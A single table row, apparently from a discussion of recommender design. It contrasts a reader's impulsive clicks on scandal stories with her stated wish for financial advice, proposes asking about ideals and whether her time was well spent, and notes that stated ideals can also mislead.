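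| Impulses replace considered choices | A reader clicks on scandals but wants financial advice | Ask about ideals, or which posts she wants to see, and later whether her time was well spent | She describes an ideal that wouldn't suit her |
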